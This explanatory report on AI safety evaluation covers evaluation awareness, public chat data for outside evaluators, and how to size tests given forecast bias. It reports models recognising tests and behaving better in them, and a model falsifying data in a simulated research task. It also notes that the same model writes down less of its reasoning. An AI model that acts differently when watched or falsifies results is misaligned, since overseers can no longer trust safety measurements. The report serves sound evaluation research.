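A model with evaluation awareness, meaning it can tell when it is being tested, may behave better in a test than in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness by giving GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic and 5.12% of those from Deployment Simulation. In its reasoning, it often mentioned obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

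A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being in an alignment test. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming, 1.2% of those from tests for cheating on tasks and 0.018% of those from real traffic.

Recognition affects a harm rate only if it changes what the model does. In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, and would be equally likely to cause harm in the rest, then

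measured rate = (1 − a) × real rate

When a is 50%, the real rate is twice the measured one. At 98.9% it is about 91 times as high, and at 100% the test provides no information about the real rate. A larger test wouldn't change these ratios.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, encountered this problem with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, one of Apollo's tests gave the model a simulated research task on AI welfare. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra never falsified any. The 95% upper bound on its falsification rate with that prompt is about 0.015%, so sampling error leaves very little uncertainty.

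Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, because it had only three days and the rates of awareness were high, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The AI publication Transformer adds that the true rate of awareness may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did.

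Deployment Simulation reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding every task where either model showed awareness barely changed the comparison of flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check misses any awareness that the models didn't write down.

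### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside researchers, who can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the resulting rates with those in real traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

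If a behaviour occurs 25 times per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 100,000 gives a relative sampling error of about 20%. That is far smaller than the usual error from using old conversations, so an outside evaluator with 100,000 WildChat conversations would usually gain more from newer data than from a larger sample.

The size of the error depends heavily on the type of misbehaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents and tools than for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it includes few of the situations where those failures arise. Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly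 tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Ranking models may be easier than estimating their rates, because a bias that affects every model equally doesn't change the order. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from each of 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, and the two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs. The judge may have been biased towards OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that was also an OpenAI model.

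### Allowing for bias before setting n

A developer with a record of past forecasts can first correct for bias that seems stable. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, and the real rate was 56.0, or 1.49 times as high. Multiplying GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 by 1.49 gives about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. Across the nine types of harmful content that have forecast and real rates for both models, the same kind of correction would have reduced GPT-5.4's typical error only from about 1.48-fold to 1.39-fold and would have made some forecasts worse.

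The developer then needs an allowance for the bias that remains. Let B be the largest factor by which it expects the real rate to exceed the test rate. The model passes if

B × (upper confidence bound from the test) ≤ p*

This is the same as testing against a stricter limit of p*/B, so the developer should use p*/B when calculating n. A zero-failure test then needs about 3B/p* outputs. For a 1% threshold, a B of 1.5 raises the number of outputs needed from 299 to 448. The running example's 400 clean outputs give an upper bound of 0.746%, so they meet the 1% threshold only if B is at most 1.34.

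GPT-5.4's uncorrected forecasts suggest how large B might have to be. The real rate was more than twice the forecast in 5 of the 20 categories. A B of 3.6 would have covered 19 of the 20, all except calculator hacking, and would raise the number of outputs needed for a zero-failure test at a 1% threshold to 1,077. The gaps between the forecast and real rates include some sampling error, so using them to choose B is slightly cautious. But if B is too small for 1 category in 20 and the confidence bound fails 5% of the time, the total chance of error could approach 10%.

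When the model produces some harmful outputs in testing, a modest increase in B can mean the test needs many more outputs. Suppose the release threshold is 10 per 100,000 and the model's rate under test conditions is 4 per 100,000. The table shows how many independent outputs the test needs for the model to have a slightly better than even chance of passing.

| Allowance for bias, B | Limit for the test, per 100,000 | Test outputs needed |
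|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 275,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.4 million |
| 2.5 or more | 4 or less | no number is enough |

Before paying for a large test, the developer should therefore use a pilot test or the previous model's results to estimate the rate it will measure, and compare that estimate with p*/B. If the estimate is close to p*/B or above it, the money is better spent on making the model safer or on reducing B, for example by using more recent conversations or a more faithful copy of the product.
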